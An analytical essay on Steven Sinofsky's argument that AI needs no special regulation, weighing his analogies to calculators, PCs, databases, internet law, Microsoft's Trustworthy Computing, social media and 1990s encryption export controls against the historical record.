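# Steven Sinofsky's analogies between AI regulation and earlier technology panics

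## Who Steven Sinofsky is and how his historical argument runs

Steven Sinofsky is an American software executive and investor who once ran Microsoft's Office and Windows businesses. Since 2023 he has argued from history that governments should not write special rules for artificial intelligence. People also feared computers, databases, the internet and encryption. He thinks most of those fears either never came true or concerned problems that engineers and courts later dealt with, and that governments acting on them early would have lost the benefits of the technology. He sees the worry about AI as another technology panic, meaning public alarm that later looks out of proportion to the harm the technology did. He opposes regulation in advance, or rules that take effect before the harm they address has occurred.

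Sinofsky joined Microsoft in 1989 as a software engineer and, according to Console's *Dev War Stories*, oversaw six major releases of Office before he took charge of Windows 7 and Windows 8. His memoir *Hardcore Software*, which he began publishing as a newsletter at the end of 2020, describes his earlier work on C++ tools for Windows programmers and his time as technical assistant to Bill Gates, just as the web took off. He was also at the company during the government's antitrust case against it, and he left in November 2012. He now publishes his essays on AI in the same newsletter. Because of this career, much of his evidence is first-hand, though it comes from someone who built and sold the products in question.

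His other tie is to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with money in AI companies. *Steven Sinofsky*, a profile on the firm's site, lists him as a board partner. In a blog post quoted in CRN's *Former Windows Chief Sinofsky Joins VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz*, he explained that he would represent the firm on the boards of companies it backs without joining it full-time. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) lists the firm among the signatories of a letter of 24 July 2026 that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. None of this makes his history wrong. But he asks readers to distrust rules that large AI firms helped to write because those firms had money at stake, and readers can fairly be wary of his argument for the same reason.

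### The 2023 executive order

His longest essay on the subject attacks President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. Most of the order told federal agencies to produce reports, guidance and recommendations, many of them within a year, on matters from biological weapons to civil rights and immigration. Its main direct demand on private companies was a reporting duty. A company that trained a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold, had to tell the federal government about the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests.

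Sinofsky quotes the executive order's reporting thresholds in *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any computing cluster in a single data centre with very fast internal links and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Commerce could replace these provisional thresholds. Companies did not need a licence to train or release a model.

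President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Sinofsky had anticipated something like this in 2023, when he complained that Trump and Biden had each undone a batch of the previous president's orders on his first day in office. He compared building technology under such orders to working under constant threat of a reorganisation.

### Five premises

Sinofsky published the essay in the week of the order and goes through the text more or less section by section. He does not set out a formal argument, but five premises do the work:

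1. Each earlier computing technology met confident alarms about what it would do to people and society.
2. Governments regulated problems they knew about and left the inventions alone.
3. The benefits were large, and existing law, markets and later engineering handled the harms.
4. Rules made in advance would have blocked the benefits and favoured the established firms.
5. AI now is relevantly like those technologies then.

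He concludes that AI needs no rules of its own before real problems appear. Until then, he thinks it is enough to apply existing law to conduct or harm that has already happened.

Sinofsky states premise 1 more confidently than his evidence supports. He names *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* and a *Star Trek* episode about a computer that takes over a starship captain's job, and says that people wrote books and universities debated the danger to society. These are signs of unease, but he reads the fiction as optimistic in the end, and he identifies no bill or agency proposal of the 1970s that would have restricted microprocessors or databases.

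He sums up premise 2 this way: "We regulated problems we knew about not inventions we hoped to not have." An example from his own career is Trustworthy Computing, the company-wide effort Microsoft started in the early 2000s to make its software secure. By then the PC was about twenty years old and everyone knew how it failed. If someone had demanded the same thing in 1990, for instance by requiring all software to accept security patches, the industry could not have complied, because it lacked the connections, testing tools and engineering discipline to patch reliably. He thinks requiring AI to give trustworthy answers is the same mistake, like requiring software in 1990 to be certified free of bugs.

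Sinofsky bases much of premise 3 on spreadsheets. Early ones contained errors, some of them terrible, but users learned to check the results and software makers worked hard on the arithmetic, without a regulator stepping in first. He describes a similar pattern in jobs. People expected the PC to put typists and bookkeepers out of work at once, but the word processor and the spreadsheet drew more people into those tasks. He has also long held that existing regulation already covers every use of AI. He argues, for example, that a doctor who made a bad diagnosis could never escape liability by blaming the computer.

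Premise 5 must extend the lesson of the first four to AI, and Sinofsky supports it mainly by comparing levels of maturity. He writes that AI in 2023 was about as mature as the PC in 1990, a machine with no networking and two megabytes of memory that hardly worked as intended. He states that AI is not advancing at the exponential rates of microprocessors, data storage or the early web, but then says that nobody has a reliable measure of AI capabilities or of their speed. If the second claim is right, he cannot know the first. He also writes that there are no AI products in the market, and hence no problems in the market, just after referring to AI products that had been on sale for less than a year. Earlier he had marvelled at how many people could use AI immediately, when only a tiny community could use a microprocessor or the internet in 1980. That matters for his case because a technology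 that reaches the public faster leaves less time to learn about its faults before they spread.

### The speed limit, the packet and IBM

Premise 4 concerns rules that nobody made, so Sinofsky has to imagine them. He asks the reader to go back to the 1970s.

Suppose that when microprocessors were new, someone in authority had worried about machines that could do arithmetic faster than the best human. They might eliminate the jobs of people who calculate for a living, or an enemy might use them to calculate faster than the United States. So the government limits how fast a processor may run, or how large a number it may compute. Because processors are general-purpose parts, a limit meant to prevent one feared use would also restrict all the others, including AI and uses nobody has thought of yet. Sinofsky enjoys the irony that people can be alarmed by AI today only because nobody held back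 the chips, databases and networks it depends on.

In his second case, about the internet, fear of an all-knowing communications network leads to legal limits either on the size and speed of packets (the small blocks that computers divide data into before sending it) or on the number of computers that may connect to one another. Here the damage would compound, because a network becomes more useful as more people join it.

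The database case adds a company that benefits from the regulation. The government decides that large databases are dangerous and lets only IBM, then the dominant computer company, make them. Everyone else must keep their databases below a certain size or follow rules so burdensome that no small company could raise the money to compete. IBM helped to write the rules and knows all the officials. This is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules meant to restrain them and end up better off. Sinofsky is sure that IBM would have welcomed the chance.

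"These are not fantasies," Sinofsky insists, citing again the books, the films and the university debates. That evidence shows only that somebody might have wanted such limits. His thought experiments do support a narrower point, that a numerical cap fixed early on a general-purpose technology would very probably have been a serious mistake. He also imagines a law limiting spreadsheets to 255 rows on the grounds that larger ones would be too complex for humans to fathom, when the real reason for the number was a hardware limit that would be out of date in five years. Any programmer, he says, could work around it. If so, the rule would have been a nuisance, much less than the wall across innovation that he describes in the same passage.

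### Reports, bans and small firms

All of these imagined rules are bans or caps, but the 2023 executive order mostly required reports. A more accurate analogy would be a rule requiring the maker of the world's fastest processor to describe it to the Commerce Department and hand over its test results. Such a rule seems very unlikely to have stopped the PC.

Sinofsky answers that paperwork can exclude firms just as well. New software companies already struggle to meet the basic security and privacy requirements for selling to large customers. He counts 29 officials at or near cabinet rank whom the order names to oversee or contribute to AI regulation, with room to add more. He argues that only the largest companies could deal with that many departments or call the White House deputy chief of staff who chaired the effort.

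This is partly right, because a fixed cost of compliance burdens a small firm more than a large one, but it is wrong about this order. The 29 officials were members of a White House council that coordinated the agencies' work, and a start-up did not have to satisfy each of them. Training a model with 10^26 operations cost around $100 million at the time, so the reporting duty applied first to the richest developers and not to small companies.

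In a subtler version of the charge, Sinofsky suspects that the leading labs proposed those thresholds because they knew the numbers would not affect their own plans. Later entrants would become subject to the rule after the incumbents had built relationships with the agencies. This could happen, particularly as computing gets cheaper and more firms reach a fixed number. But he writes "I have no idea" about where the numbers came from, and offers "a good guess" that they came from people who testified before Congress. Although the essay's subtitle calls the order "a clear case of regulatory capture", the essay offers only a motive and an opportunity, with no document or witness to support the claim.

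His better argument is that the reports, which the order required from agencies within 100, 180 and 270 days, would contain many recommendations to curtail AI, because no agency wants to be the one that was lenient before an attack. He also thought that merely treating AI as special would do damage, even without a ban. Insurers could charge more to a doctor or architect who used it, and lawyers would find it easier to sue.

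California came closer to a binding law with SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Sinofsky's 2023 essay predates the bill, and his 2026 essay on law schools does not mention it.

### The argument in 2026

That later essay appeared on 11 July 2026, two days after the University of Chicago Law School published an AI strategy. In *240. Banning AI in Law School*, Sinofsky (2026) responds to the strategy with a story from 1982. Two students brought computers to a criminal law exam at Harvard. At least one of the computers was an Osborne 1, a "portable" machine that weighed 25 pounds. Other students worried about fairness, deans held meetings, and the *Wall Street Journal* covered the dispute on its front page. Harvard banned computers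 from exams, but within a few years they were everywhere in law schools.

The title oversells the parallel. Chicago banned laptops, tablets and phones in core first-year classes as a pilot, and LawNext's *UChicago Law Bans Laptops From 1L Classrooms* (2026) reports that the same strategy brings AI tools into the curriculum. The ABA Journal adds that the school may encourage older students to experiment with AI in their electives. Berkeley's law school, which in May barred students from using AI for assignments and exams, would have been a better example for him. Several readers who replied to Sinofsky (2026) thought he had missed the purpose of such rules. One wrote that nobody takes a forklift to the gym, and that schools keep calculators out of the first mathematics classes so that children learn to calculate.

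The Harvard story also fits poorly with premise 4. Harvard did restrict one use of the computer in advance, but the computer spread anyway because students kept using it for notes, outlines and assignments. The narrow rule left nearly all the benefits in place.

A second story in the essay, from Cornell in 1983, supports his argument better. The university bought two $10,000 Wang machines for an experiment on whether students wrote better on a word processor than on a typewriter. Its designers assumed that students would draft by hand and then book time on the machines to type up their drafts. Students composed at the screen instead, so the machines were always overbooked. Sinofsky had his own Osborne computer but needed the dean's permission to use it. He concludes that the people in charge had no idea how the tool would change the work. This is probably the best reason he gives anywhere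 for waiting to regulate, since even sensible, honest officials with reasonable fears can write rules for a way of working that is about to disappear.

He then turns to the burden of proof. "The ability to express concern does not replace the need to demonstrate harm," he writes, and he calls preemptive regulation the enemy of progress. He grants "some truth" to the objection that this time is different but says people made the same claims about the PC. He concedes that he cannot prove AI will turn out as well as PCs or the internet did, but he thinks the signs point that way.

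One of those signs is a statistic about false citations generated by AI in court filings. He found a list of just over 1,000 cases and compared it with some 65 million new cases a year, a rate of about one in 65,000. The comparison understates the problem, because the 65 million include every case in which no lawyer used AI, and the 1,000 include only the fabrications that came to a judge's attention. His legal point still holds, however, since courts were dealing with lawyers who stretched the facts long before AI, and the same rules still apply. He writes that liability, copyright, civil rights and antitrust law all cover AI already, and that nobody is confused about who is accountable.

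Sinofsky then returned to federal policy in response to events in Washington. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) reports that on 22 July the president's science adviser accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling a model made by the American developer Anthropic. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The next day, Sinofsky published essay 241 in *Hardcore Software*, "Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is". In its subtitle, he calls the case for government intervention short-sighted and technically weak.

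Four days later, a16z released an interview with Sinofsky, *Steven Sinofsky: AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). According to the firm's summary, he argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it, and that existing laws may already address many of the risks. The conversation also covered the precautionary principle, the view that a possible serious harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proven it. The "yet" in the title suggests that new rules may be justified later, but neither the 2023 essay nor the one on law schools specifies how much harm, or what kind, would be enough.

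In essay 242, dated 30 August, he applied premise 5 to hacking. According to its subtitle, AI changes "the speed and scale of computer security" but not the nature of the problem. Essay 243, dated 29 September and titled "Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…", is introduced as a history of the US government controlling technology and abusing it, with encryption as an example. He had already complained in 2023 that the state had kept facial recognition for itself while discouraging everyone else from using it. In the law school essay he turned that complaint into a rule of thumb that people should expect control or oppression if the government alone will use a new technology before it approves or weakens it for everybody else.

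## Fears about PCs, databases, the internet and social media, and what governments did

Sinofsky's first three premises are claims about the past, and they are strongest for calculators and PCs, which governments barely regulated.

### Calculators, typists and bookkeepers

In *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, Sinofsky recalls that the first pocket calculators arrived while he was at school and that "alarmists" in the media predicted the end of learning. Congress did not act on this fear, but some schools did. According to The Harvard Independent, a student newspaper, schools in the 1970s tried to keep calculators out of algebra exams, and a decade later the national body of mathematics teachers endorsed them.

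The teachers had a point about young children, though. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade (age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Chris Hoofnagle, who helped write Berkeley law school's strict AI policy, uses the calculator example for the opposite purpose to Sinofsky's. He says in an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* (2026) that you wouldn't give a second grader a calculator. Sinofsky (2025), in *From Typewriters to Transformers*, grants that teachers "were right" to fear for handwriting once pupils had typewriters, since he could barely write cursive by the time he reached college. He thinks typewriters were worth that loss, and few people would disagree.

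Sinofsky makes a bolder claim about jobs. He writes that there was an "immense explosion" in the number of employees doing typists' and bookkeepers' tasks with advanced skills, rather than the instant unemployment people had feared. The employment figures are less positive. The United States had about a million typists and word-processor operators in the mid-1980s, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 297,000 in 2000 and only about 45,000 in the early 2020s. The radio programme *Planet Money* calculated in 2015 that the country had lost some 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained some 600,000 accountants.

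The people who predicted instant unemployment were wrong, but a prediction that typing would end as an occupation within a working lifetime would have been right. Sinofsky's sentence is true of the tasks, since nearly every office worker now types, including lawyers, who in the early 1980s stopped typing as soon as they qualified. Spreadsheets also made financial analysis so cheap that firms wanted far more of it. In *Banning AI in Law School*, Sinofsky (2026) describes relatives in banking who thought the computer was something an intern used to work out an answer. They did not foresee that bankers would soon test thousands of variations on a question.

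Forecasts of mass unemployment have a poor record too. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener expected factory automation to make the joblessness of the Great Depression "look like a picnic". New technology still disrupted individual careers, such as those of older bookkeepers in the 1980s. Sinofsky acknowledges that such disruption is "enormously difficult" for individuals, and credits employers, private trainers and community colleges with retraining people. Most community colleges are public, so taxpayers paid for part of what he presents as the market's response.

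### Databases and the privacy laws of the 1970s

Congress spent much of the 1970s writing rules for computer files about people. Sinofsky describes the decade as a time when optimism prevailed in Washington and regulators kept to problems they knew about, which is wrong for databases.

Fears about databases began in the 1960s, when officials proposed a National Data Center to bring federal statistical records together on computers. Members of Congress held hearings on the threat to privacy in 1966, and the plan was abandoned. Credit bureaus had long sold files containing errors and neighbourhood gossip, and they were starting to computerise them when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. The act limited the purposes for which a bureau could release a file and required it to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. It also gave people a right to learn what was in their file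 and to dispute it.

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published a report on automated personal data systems, *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*. It proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles:

- No organisation should keep a record system whose very existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
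- They must be able to stop information collected for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- They must be able to correct a record.
- Whoever keeps the records must make sure they are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

The committee wanted Congress to make this code binding on private as well as public systems. It decided against a licensing agency, partly because licensing would be costly and might hold back useful applications of computers. Sinofsky could have cited that reasoning in support of his own argument.

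The Privacy Act of 1974 put much of the code into law, but only for federal agencies. Congress explained in the Act that computers had "greatly magnified the harm to individual privacy that can occur", a phrase that covers possible future harm as well as past harm. An earlier Senate bill would have covered private companies and created a privacy board, but Congress dropped both provisions before passing the Act.

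Premise 2 holds only in a weaker form. The credit law addressed a known problem, as Sinofsky's model requires, but the committee and the Privacy Act were responding at least partly to what computers were about to make possible. Yet these rules concerned the use of records, and did not cap the size of a database or reserve the business for IBM. The industry did well under them. Oracle, for example, was founded in 1977 and sold its first relational database two years later.

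Sweden regulated databases more strictly than the US government ever tried to. Its Data Act of 1973 required a licence from a public board for computerised registers of personal data, a rule similar to the one Sinofsky invents as an example of absurd regulation. The scheme was clumsy and the board's caseload became a burden, but people in Sweden kept using databases. Lawmakers eased the licence requirement in the 1980s and replaced the whole law in 1998.

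Harm did grow in the area Congress left out. Signal's *NDSS Keynote* argues that the continuing failure to protect privacy has let a handful of American companies hold vast amounts of personal data, which they will hand over when a government orders them to. Sinofsky largely agrees. In the same essay that praises the hands-off approach of the 1970s, he writes that "more substantial laws around data privacy" are most needed now, above all for government.

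### Public money and special laws for the internet

Sinofsky remembers people fearing in 1995 that ready answers would replace thought, that people would steal other people's work and that everyone would grow lazy. Congress worried more about pornography, and the Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down the act's main provisions the next year because they also suppressed lawful speech among adults. The act is a good example for Sinofsky's case because alarm produced a bad law.

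Otherwise, policy that decade was deliberately light. In 1997 the Clinton administration said that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. In 1998 Congress temporarily banned new taxes on internet access and required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13.

But the government had already built the network that it then regulated lightly. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, and from the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation funded the backbone that linked American universities. For years the foundation's rules kept ordinary commercial traffic off that backbone. Officials also intervened in the telephone market so that internet companies could reach customers. Blair Levin, chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission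 in those years, says in *Beyond Preemption* that the big idea was competition, "but it required a certain kind of regulation" to stop the regional telephone companies from dominating everything. Sinofsky's own firm, a16z, published that conversation. Sinofsky credits government agencies with inventing technologies but leaves out the rules that helped newcomers sell them.

Section 230, the part of the 1996 act that survived, is a bigger problem for premise 3. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy was legally a publisher of its users' posts because it moderated them. A company that tried to keep its forums clean took on more liability than one that did nothing. Section 230 removed that extra liability by providing that an online service is not the publisher or speaker of what others post, and by protecting good-faith moderation. Its stated aims, as noted in a discussion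 hosted by the free-speech group FIRE, included encouraging filtering tools for parents and ensuring vigorous enforcement of criminal law.

Many people credit this law with making the consumer internet possible, and they may well be right. But it was a special rule for a new technology, and it displaced the ordinary law that Sinofsky says is sufficient. Galloway points out in *Facebook … What To Do?* that a factory that dumps chemicals in a river gets sued, and that the threat of lawsuits reduces the need for regulation, but social media companies are largely immune. The 1990s therefore do not show that enforcement after the fact works, because Congress had removed much of that enforcement.

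A draft report for California's governor claimed in 2025 that regulators had missed an opportunity to secure the internet in the mid-1970s. The Internet Governance Project rebuts this claim. In 1975 there was no settled internet protocol, there were hardly any personal computers, and the researchers had no plan for a global public medium. The Project argues that regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the problems, while telephone companies and authoritarian governments would have used the process to protect themselves. This is Sinofsky's argument with better historical support, and it is convincing for 1975 but weaker for each year after that.

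### Trustworthy Computing and the price of waiting

In November 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet. It spread partly by exploiting a buffer overflow, an error in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites memory that controls what the program does next. In July 2001 the Code Red worm exploited the same kind of error in Microsoft's web server software and infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September.

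Sinofsky presents Microsoft's response, the Trustworthy Computing programme, as the model for dealing with a technology's faults, which is to wait until they are known and then fix them. (He dates the programme to 2000, but Bill Gates announced it in January 2002.) Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) collects participants' recollections. A small team had already been helping product groups write safer code, but it could not keep up. In late 2001 the group behind the .NET programming tools stopped development, trained everyone in security and looked for vulnerabilities. Gates then sent a memo telling the whole company to make its products as "available, reliable and secure" as electricity. In *Mega-Scale, Mega-Complexity*, Sinofsky (2022) quotes the memo's most practical instruction, which was to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features.

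The market was pushing in the same direction. Cherry (2001), in *Get Secure, Stay Secure*, notes that a senior analyst at Gartner, whose advice many companies buy, had recommended considering alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Microsoft halted much of its Windows development while about 8,500 developers took security training and reviewed the code. Internet News' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* reports that the company planned for this work to take 30 days, but it took nearly twice that. From 2003 Microsoft released security fixes on a fixed monthly schedule. It also added automatic defences against whole classes of attack to its compilers, and extended the Security Development Lifecycle, a standard process for building security into each product, from Windows to the rest of the company.

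Progress was slow. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) called 2002 a quiet year, with 72 security bulletins and no major worm. Days later the Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, and Blaster followed in August. eWeek's *Microsoft Security Foundation is Cracked* judged that the new code was much better but the old code underneath it was still a problem. Ten years after the memo, security experts inside and outside the company told eWeek that Windows had become significantly harder to compromise.

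Sinofsky is right that requiring "bug free" software in 1990 would have been laughable, but his comparison skips the twelve years between then and Bill Gates' 2002 memo on Trustworthy Computing. Windows could fetch updates over the internet from 1998. In eWeek's *Gates*, a critic of Microsoft blamed many of the security holes on "just sloppy programming practices". BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), written by a veteran of Microsoft's security response team, says that before the memo the staff wanted to do the right thing but lacked the resources and priority. Singer's *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* (2003) quotes an email in which Gates instead said that few in the industry had fully anticipated the scale of the new risks.

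If the insider is right, engineers knew enough by the late 1990s to do considerably better, and a modest rule would have been feasible, such as a deadline for fixing serious holes that outsiders reported. Such a rule would have had drawbacks, since a hurried patch can break things. Without one, customers bore the harm from the delay, and they could not easily sue because their software licences disclaimed almost all liability. No agency held Microsoft responsible for Code Red. The Federal Trade Commission did use existing law against the company in August 2002, but over false promises about the security of its Passport sign-in service, and it obtained twenty years of outside audits.

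### Social media

Neither the 2023 essay nor the law school essay contains an example from social media, and the subject appears in none of the titles of Sinofsky's posts between May 2025 and September 2026. He seems to have said very little about it publicly, which is a large gap in a history of technology panics. His colleague Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, has offered a defence. According to a podcast summary by StationLM, Ramaswamy called it "kind of a fairy tale" that anyone at the outset of the internet could have foreseen how people would use and misuse social media. That is fair for 1995, but by the early 2010s, when teenagers were moving onto smartphones, people could already see the products.

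American lawmakers mostly talked. *In Techno Parentis*, an article on teenagers and the First Amendment, counts 40 congressional hearings in three years. It adopts the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein's explanation for the delay: users could not see the design choices that shaped their behaviour, and by the time the effects became visible, the products were tied to social life and business interests. Other countries have moved faster. Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on the major platforms in December 2025, and Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* lists Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, France, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Slovenia among the countries that have enacted or are preparing limits.

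Researchers disagree about whether the alarm is justified. Murthy (2024), then surgeon general, argued in *Surgeon General* that young people's mental health was an emergency in which nobody could wait for perfect information. He said that symptoms of anxiety and depression were twice as likely in adolescents whose daily use of social media exceeded three hours. After Babel's *Marshall McLuhan on Why Content Moderation is a Red Herring* holds that smartphones with social media changed childhood for the worse. But the psychologist Candice Odgers, who has tracked thousands of 10- to 14-year-olds since 2008 using phone, school and sleep data, thinks the panic is mostly fiction, according to Platformer. Amy Orben, another psychologist, found that technology use accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation in adolescents' well-being, about as much as eating potatoes. Future, a magazine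 that a16z used to publish, repeated the comparison.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Murthy's figure is a correlation, and unhappy teenagers may spend longer online. Orben's is an average, which could conceal serious harm to a minority. Both also compare heavier users with lighter ones, so they would miss a harm that affects everybody at once. Bursztyn and Sunstein (2026), in *There Is a Better Way to Get Kids Off Screens*, are concerned with that kind of harm, in which teenagers are trapped on a platform because leaving alone is too hard. In a 2023 experiment by Bursztyn and three colleagues, college students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for a month while their peers stayed on, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave together. The popularity of such a product is poor evidence that its users are better off because it exists. This matters for premise 3, which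 depends on markets correcting harms.

A remedy for a real problem can still be a bad one. Sampson (2025), in *Ban on under-16s accessing social media in Australia*, severely criticises the platforms' business model but opposes the ban, seeing "a degree of moral panic" in it. Techdirt has documented confusion in how the ban works and harm to disabled children. Juries in New Mexico and California have heard cases against social media companies. Ben Sperry, a critic of that kind of liability, discusses the cases in Mobile Dev Memo's *Considering the future of Section 230*. This enforcement after the fact has come roughly two decades after Facebook opened to the general public, and children who joined at 13 in its first years are now over thirty.

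### Panic cycles and the alarms they leave out

Some research supports Sinofsky's sense that all this has happened before. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Grady and Castro describe a four-stage cycle. At first, few people know the technology and fear is low. Then activists, threatened industries, journalists and politicians amplify one another's alarm until it peaks. Fear declines as the public gets used to the technology, and finally the alarmists move on to something newer. Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and films. In the 1920s, for instance, newspapers blamed jazz for suicide, murder and bodily ailments. Grady and Castro conclude that lawmakers should pause any legislation aimed at generative AI.

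Their own cases do not fit the cycle neatly. They call musicians' fear of losing work to recordings "clearly unfounded", but sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work around 1930. They mock the composer John Philip Sousa for saying that records would ruin singing, but concede that he had a legitimate complaint about copying. Congress agreed, and in 1909 gave composers a right to payment for mechanical reproductions.

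Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a similar pattern but draws nearly the opposite lesson. She starts with a paediatrician who declared in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In Orben's cycle, a new technology alarms society and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists lack a theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start over. On this account, panics usually end because a newer technology draws everyone's attention away before the scientists can finish. The end of an alarm about radio or television is therefore little evidence of whether the alarm was correct.

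Orben finds the precautionary principle too extreme. She also warns that the past may be too different from the future to predict a new technology's effects, and that truly harmful technologies are "just a matter of time". Her main worry about waiting comes from David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, society has been built around it and controlling it is slow and expensive. She suggests deciding early, monitoring the results continually and correcting mistakes. In a later University of Cambridge article, she says scientists' current methods cannot deal with the pace of digital technology.

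Lists of past panics also tend to leave out the alarms that proved right. Suppose a century produced 100 alarms about new technologies, of which 70 faded and 30 proved right. People would remember the 70 as panics and the other 30, if at all, as safety problems, because those ended in laws and standards that now seem obvious. A historian looking for panics would find the 70 and report that every one was exaggerated. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a psychology preprint, comes close to this error when it says history has "repeatedly demonstrated" that early concerns turn out inflated and then inaccurate. Anyone using the past to forecast AI needs to know what share of all alarms came to nothing, and neither Sinofsky nor the Center for Data Innovation estimates it.

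Lists of technology panics can leave out fears that led to legislation. In the 1960s, people feared that companies would judge them on secret and inaccurate credit files. Congress passed a law, and nobody now calls the episode a panic. Lists can also include dangers that repairs may have averted, such as the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and governments and companies spent vast sums on fixing the problem. When little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, since countries that did much less also came through well, but the outcome doesn't show what would have happened without the repairs.

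The legal scholar Dickinson shares Sinofsky's distaste for new rules but gives a different history. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that existing general law can handle AI, and describes a pattern of wonder, fear and then legislation that has recurred since the printing press. If he is right that governments have so often legislated out of fear, Sinofsky's premise 2 is wrong as a general description, and many of these technologies flourished in spite of early laws. Dickinson thinks most of those laws did damage, though he accepts that the urge to write new ones is sometimes "sensible".

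## Encryption controls and the Microsoft antitrust case

Sinofsky's imagined limits on processors and packets have a real counterpart. Until 2000, the US government restricted the export of strong encryption because hostile states and criminals might use it to hide their messages. These controls were meant to prevent future harm, whereas the government's 1998 lawsuit against Microsoft, then Sinofsky's employer, concerned things the company had already done.

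### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Before the 1970s hardly anyone outside government used it. Arms-export rules covered cipher systems as military technology, but Foley (2019) explains in *Regulating Contested Reality* that the rules drew little notice until businesses began to network their computers and academics began to study encryption. In 1976 the government announced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for companies and less sensitive official use.

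The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to hold back the academic research but had no legal authority to do so. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms rules to publications was unconstitutional. The agency settled for a voluntary review scheme, and by 1982 researchers had submitted 25 papers without problems. Companies, however, needed a licence to sell encryption software abroad, and in the 1990s quick approval usually required a key of no more than 40 bits.

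The distinction between speech and products led to some absurd results. Kahn (2026) recalls in *‘Fix this code’* that in 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a notice on the back saying that the shirt was a munition and could not leave the country. The same year, MIT Press published the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, as a book that anyone abroad could scan. Federal investigators were then pursuing PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, over the spread of the software itself.

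Sinofsky thinks the 2023 executive order was "backing into" the same absurdity as the T-shirt. The government could not ban the publication of code, he writes, so it waited until somebody compiled the code into a product and banned that. He expected the government to treat open-source AI models the same way. He also compares the order's list of dangers, such as weapons design and automated hacking, to the language officials once used "to temporarily ban encryption".

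"Ban" is too strong a word, because Americans could use strong encryption within the United States while the export controls were in force. Sinofsky also suggests that secure online commerce might not exist if the government had not backed down, but Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995, when the controls still applied.

The closest thing to a domestic control was Clipper, a telephone encryption chip that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Two government agencies would each hold half of the chip's key, and investigators with a warrant could combine the halves. Researchers objected that a store of keys would attract thieves. In 1994 one of them, at AT&T, found a flaw in the design, and Clipper was never widely used.

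### Key lengths and compute thresholds

An attacker who knows how a cipher works can try every key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 × 10^12. DES used 56-bit keys, which have 2^16 = 65,536 times as many possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. Whether either key length is enough to prevent this attack depends on the speed of the attacker's machine.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion DES keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

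- about 12 seconds for 40 bits
- about nine days for 56 bits
- about 10^20 years for 128 bits, a length that American browsers already offered at home

In July 1998 the machine won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys.

Officials raised the limits slowly. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries. According to New America, a think tank, the rules had by then led many companies to sell weaker versions abroad or stay out of foreign markets, and experts in the mid-1990s had projected losses in the billions of dollars. Foreign firms meanwhile built their own products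 from the published DES design. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using weak, export-grade keys.

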